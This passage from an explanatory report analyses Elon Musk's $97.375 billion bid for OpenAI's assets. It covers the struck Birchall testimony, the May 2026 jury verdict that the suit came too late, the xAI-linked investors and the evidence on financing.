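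Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid*, instead reported that the bid became open to questioning because Musk's lawyers had failed to object to a document during his cross-examination. Both things may have happened, since OpenAI raised the bid with Musk before Birchall testified.

It isn't clear why Toberoff took the risk. Savitt had suggested that Musk tried to take OpenAI for himself, and Toberoff may have wanted jurors to hear in response that the bid was meant to protect the charity. If so, Birchall was a poor choice of witness, because the people best placed to explain the bid were Musk, who had already testified, and Toberoff, who was acting as a lawyer in the case.

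On 1 May, Gonzalez Rogers said she would strike Birchall's testimony about the bid because he had no personal knowledge of it (Swift, 2026, *Musk fixer's testimony about $97bn bid for OpenAI will be struck*). Witnesses may generally testify only to what they know first-hand, and Birchall seems to have learned the purpose of the bid from lawyers.

The ruling deprived Musk of his explanation, but it also spared him a longer inquiry into the bid in the middle of the trial. Birchall's account is weak evidence of what Musk wanted, because Birchall couldn't recall ever discussing the bid with him, though the ruling doesn't mean that the account was false.

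His explanation is close to part of OpenAI's case, since both sides said the bid was meant to affect the valuation of the nonprofit's interests. They disagreed about whether the group was also willing to buy. A bidder can want both to influence the valuation and to buy, and a bid meant to establish a market price is much more effective if the bidder is prepared to pay it.

### The verdict and the claims still open

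On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The limit was three years, and they concluded that he had known about the matters in his suit as far back as 2021, according to *Jury Rules Against Elon Musk, Says His OpenAI Lawsuit Was Too Late* (2026). The jury was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers had to make the decision. She said that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding, accepted it, and dismissed the claims from the bench.

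The verdict form published by The Decoder (2026) shows that the jurors answered only questions about the time limit, so they decided nothing about the bid. Musk made the bid in 2025, after he had sued, so it could not help them work out what he had known in 2021. They also didn't reach OpenAI's defence of "unclean hands", the rule that a court may refuse a remedy to someone who has behaved badly in the matter. That defence was about Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's employees, not the bid.

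Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Winning would be difficult because the date on which he learned something is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn a trial court's findings of fact. A party also normally has to wait until the whole case is over before appealing, and many of Musk's other claims were still undecided, as were OpenAI's counterclaims. Local News Matters reported that Molo expected to ask the judge for permission to appeal before those were resolved.

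In April 2026 OpenAI asked attorneys general to investigate Musk, and on the day of the verdict Savitt said OpenAI was preparing to pursue its counterclaims. No court appears to have ruled on them since. The verdict doesn't resolve them, and OpenAI has no comparable problem with time limits because it filed them two months after the bid.

If the counterclaims go to trial, OpenAI will have to prove that Musk and xAI never meant to buy the assets, or at least that they misled the public about their aims. It would need evidence it didn't get before the 2026 trial, such as the group's internal messages and any financial analysis behind the price. Musk's side would find it harder to withhold that material as legal advice now that Birchall has testified that the bid was strictly a business deal.

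## The investors and their ties to xAI

Toberoff named seven buyers in the letter. The first was xAI, a direct competitor of OpenAI, and at least four of the other six had already invested in one or more of Musk's companies. OpenAI called the investors "close confederates of Musk" in its counterclaims. Those ties raise the question of whether any of the six had decided for itself that OpenAI, Inc.'s assets were worth $97.375 billion. They don't make the bid a sham, since investors often back someone who has made them money before.

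### The seven named buyers

TechCrunch's *These are the investors funding Musk's $97 billion OpenAI takeover attempt* is the main source on the firms' earlier holdings. xAI also named some investors in its two 2024 funding rounds, which raised $6 billion each. Fortune (2024) reported the names from the May round, and xAI (2024) published those from December.

| Buyer in the letter | Founder or head | Named in xAI's 2024 rounds? | Other ties to Musk's companies |
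|---|---|---|---|
| X.AI Corp. | Elon Musk | n/a | n/a |
| Valor Management | Antonio Gracias | Both | Early SpaceX investor; Gracias was a Tesla director |
| Vy Fund III | Alexander Tamas | Both | SpaceX, The Boring Company, Neuralink |
| Baron Capital Group | Ron Baron | No | Large stakes in Tesla and SpaceX |
| Atreides Management | Gavin Baker | No | Tesla; Baker first invested in SpaceX while at Fidelity |
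| Eight Partners VC (8VC) | Joe Lonsdale | No | No holding reported |
| Emanuel Capital Management | Ari Emanuel | No | No holding reported |

A firm marked "no" in the third column may still have held xAI shares, because xAI ended its December list with "amongst others". OpenAI also alleged that some of the investors had large stakes in X, but didn't say which ones.

Lonsdale, who co-founded the data company Palantir, had recently called himself "a huge fan" of DOGE, the government cost-cutting effort Musk was then running. Emanuel was chief executive of the talent agency Endeavor. TechCrunch described every outside investor except Emanuel's fund as "firmly in Musk's orbit".

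Valor's ties to xAI grew closer after the bid. Valor and Baron Capital both joined xAI's $20 billion round in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026). Valor also bought chips and leased them to an xAI subsidiary. By May 2026 xAI was part of SpaceX, where Gracias was a director. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX's auditors treated the chip deals as loans, so SpaceX recorded $9 billion of debt to Valor. Gracias controlled about 4 percent of SpaceX, the largest disclosed stake after Musk's, according to Bloomberg Law's *Gracias' Valor Stands to Pocket Billions From SpaceX IPO* (2026). These deals show how much of Valor's business depended on Musk, though they came too late to explain why it joined the bid in February 2025.

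### The xAI backers who weren't named

Many of xAI's largest backers are missing from the letter. Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, BlackRock, Fidelity, the Qatar Investment Authority, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX and the chipmaker Nvidia all invested in xAI's December 2024 round. Some of them could have invested much more in the bid than the firms Toberoff named. Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia were also among SpaceX's top investors, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*, so a firm could have a large stake in Musk's companies without being named as a bidder.

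It isn't known whether Musk's side asked any of them. Some could have been among the unnamed "others" in the letter.

Press reports in October 2024 also listed Fidelity, MGX and Nvidia among the investors in OpenAI's $6.6 billion round. They would have had good reason to stay out of the bid even if they thought the price was fair. If the bid forced OpenAI to give the nonprofit a bigger share, part of the increase would have come out of their own stakes.

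### How Musk's side recruited the group

Birchall gave the fullest account of the recruiting when Gonzalez Rogers questioned him at the trial. He said he had called each investor to ask whether they wanted to join Musk, The Verge reported. When she asked why they would, he said they had longstanding relationships with Musk's side. He told the investors the total price but no other numbers, then passed them to lawyers.

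The judge said she was "still struggling" with how he could have had conversations to raise that much money and remember so little about them. She later struck his testimony about the bid because he lacked personal knowledge. His lack of personal knowledge is a good reason to discount what he said about the bid's purpose, but a weaker reason to doubt his account of the phone calls he made himself.

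Toberoff represented some of the other bidders as well as Musk and xAI. Birchall couldn't say whether xAI had known this. Bidders often share a lawyer, but these bidders didn't necessarily want the same thing. Musk was suing to stop the conversion, and two days after the bid his lawyers offered to withdraw it if the board abandoned the conversion. Had the board accepted, an investor who thought the assets were a bargain would have lost the chance to buy them.

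### The approach to Zuckerberg

Musk also sought investors himself. On 3 February 2025, a week before the bid, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, texted him to offer help with DOGE. Musk asked in reply whether he would consider "bidding on the OpenAI IP" with him and other investors. Zuckerberg preferred to talk "live", and Musk suggested calling the next day, according to Rogelberg's *2 years after Musk challenged Zuckerberg to a cage match* (2026).

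The text shows that Musk was already looking for partners the day before the injunction hearing on 4 February, although OpenAI alleged that he turned to the bid after the hearing, while he was waiting for a ruling. The bid wasn't simply a reaction to how the hearing went, but he may still have timed it to affect the case.

Musk had disclosed his approach to Zuckerberg in sworn answers to OpenAI's questions, and a court filing by OpenAI made it public in August 2025. The filing said the two men had communicated about possible financing or investments, Meenaktshi and Kalia reported for Reuters. Neither Zuckerberg nor Meta joined the bid. OpenAI asked the court to make Meta hand over its documents about any bid, arguing that they would "shed light on the motivations". Meta replied that OpenAI should get the documents from Musk and xAI.

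Both sides can use the approach to Meta to support their case. OpenAI could present it as one competitor trying to enlist another, because Meta was spending heavily on AI and, like xAI, stood to gain if OpenAI lost ground. Musk's side could cite it as evidence that the bid was serious, because Meta was one of the few companies that could have paid a large part of the price, and someone who only wanted publicity had less need of such a wealthy partner. However, Zuckerberg's name would have brought plenty of publicity too.

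Musk's lawyers said later that month that he and xAI had already given OpenAI documents about the bid, according to Malay Mail (2025). On 29 August, Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, reported that a magistrate judge had ruled that further discovery into the offer and Meta's involvement had to wait. So OpenAI probably has some documents about the bid that the public hasn't seen.

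### The evidence on financing

The "extensive resources" that Toberoff mentioned in the letter were for completing due diligence and paperwork, not for paying the price. OpenAI complained that he had included no evidence of financing. xAI could not have paid for much of the purchase with the money it had raised. Its two funding rounds in 2024 brought in $12 billion, about an eighth of the price, and it needed money to build data centres.

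The only individual commitment to become public was tiny. According to OpenAI's counterclaims, Ron Baron told CNBC that he had committed $5 million, had done very little work on the bid and hadn't followed it closely. It would take more than 19,000 commitments of that size to reach $97.375 billion. OpenAI alleged that he first described the money as his own, although the letter named his firm. (OpenAI also wrote that the letter "was signed" on behalf of his fund, but the signature blocks in the filed copy are blank.)

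OpenAI made more of another remark by Baron. It alleged that he had suggested the point of the bid was to get "discovery" and go "behind the wall" at OpenAI, and that he must have heard this from Musk. If Baron meant discovery in the legal sense, he was describing a way to gather evidence for Musk's lawsuit. But he is an investor, not a lawyer, and may have meant due diligence, which also gives a buyer access to a company's internal information. His remark is more damaging if he meant that looking inside OpenAI was the whole purpose of the bid, as OpenAI alleged. Even then, it is weak evidence of Musk's intentions because Baron had barely followed the bid.

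Missing financing is also weaker evidence of a sham at the start of a bid than it would be later. Musk disclosed his financing for Twitter about a week after his April 2022 offer, and he eventually bought the company. OpenAI's board refused the 2025 bid after four days, but there is no public sign that the group later offered proof of funds or a better price.

No investor's signed commitment has become public, nor has a breakdown of how much each would pay. No public record shows that xAI's board approved the bid. Its approval matters because xAI had outside shareholders, whose money Musk could not treat as his own. At the hearing on 4 February, Gonzalez Rogers told Toberoff that it was "quite dangerous" for Musk to treat himself and xAI as the same in the lawsuit, according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2025). Toberoff agreed to distinguish between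 them in future filings. Six days later, he sent a letter that listed xAI, but not Musk, as a buyer.

### What xAI's shareholders could gain

The group talked publicly about OpenAI's mission, but judging by the deal's structure, Valor, Vy and xAI's other shareholders also had a financial interest.

If the bid had succeeded, the buyers would have controlled xAI's strongest competitor. They could have tried to share technology and computing power between the companies, or to merge them. A merger could have given xAI's shareholders part of a much larger business. Musk would have had great influence over both companies while they negotiated the terms. Birchall made a similar accusation against Altman, saying he was "on both sides of the table". Microsoft and OpenAI's other investors would have had good reason to worry about the terms, and competition regulators might have blocked the merger.

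xAI's shareholders could also have gained from a bid that failed, if it delayed the conversion or made it more expensive and so left OpenAI with less money to compete against xAI.

Even a small benefit to xAI could have been worth more to its shareholders than the bid cost. In late March 2025, xAI announced a valuation of $80 billion. At that valuation, a setback for OpenAI that made xAI 1 percent more valuable would have been worth $800 million to xAI's shareholders. The non-binding letter cost the bidders little beyond lawyers' fees, at least until OpenAI sued. Those who held xAI shares therefore had a motive to make a bid they expected to lose, but this doesn't show that they acted on it. Nobody has measured whether the bid helped xAI.

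The other investors had less to gain this way unless they held unannounced xAI shares. But they may have valued Musk's goodwill. SpaceX and xAI were private companies that chose who could buy their new shares, so an investor who wanted to join future rounds had a reason to agree to back the bid when Birchall called.

### xAI's complaint about OpenAI's investors

xAI had its own complaint about a competitor interfering with investors. In Musk's lawsuit, it argued that OpenAI had told investors in its October 2024 round not to fund competitors. At the February hearing, Toberoff said OpenAI and Microsoft were trying to "strangle competitors in the crib". Gonzalez Rogers pointed out that Musk had already raised $11 billion, and ordered Altman to address the allegation under oath.

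Altman denied telling any investor in that round that they could invest only on this condition, and said that to his knowledge nobody else at OpenAI had either. In her March ruling, the judge noted that xAI "could not provide a single declaration from an investor to confirm its theory", according to Courthouse News' *No injunction for Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2025). xAI had relied on newspaper reports, which she rejected as hearsay.

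Messages unsealed before the 2026 trial gave the complaint more support than xAI had been able to offer in March 2025. In October 2022, Altman wrote that OpenAI had the leverage to ask new investors for "a soft promise" not to invest in competitors. Heath's *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* reported that Greg Brockman planned to ask Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, whether he would buy OpenAI shares on that condition. The messages don't contradict Altman's denial, which was about the 2024 round, but they show that OpenAI's leaders had considered the practice two years earlier.

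If OpenAI asked for such promises in 2024, they didn't keep every investor away from xAI, since Fidelity, MGX and Nvidia reportedly backed both companies within three months. A promise could still have discouraged some investors from joining a hostile bid. The bid also casts some doubt on xAI's argument. On 4 February, xAI's lawyer told a judge that OpenAI had cut xAI off from a small pool of wealthy investors. On 10 February, he offered $97.375 billion in cash on behalf of xAI and a group of investors.

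No court has decided the matter. After the May 2026 verdict, both sides turned to a possible second trial on Musk's antitrust claims, according to Swift's *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims* (2026).

### Loyalty or price

The investors probably joined more out of loyalty to Musk than because they had judged the price for themselves. Birchall called people who already knew Musk and gave them a single figure. According to OpenAI, Baron had barely looked at the deal. The letter did not commit anyone to pay, so investors could agree to be named without first working out what the assets were worth.

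The investors may have backed the bid because they judged the price to be good, since they were professionals and the price was defensible. They may have planned to do their own analysis during due diligence. The fact that they all had ties to Musk is weak evidence against this, because Birchall doesn't seem to have called any investors without such ties.

The two motives are hard to separate. Gracias and Baron had invested in Musk's companies for years, and they may have taken his wish to buy the assets as a reason to think the assets were worth buying. Their interest would then be sincere, but their names on the letter would not be independent evidence that the assets were worth $97.375 billion.
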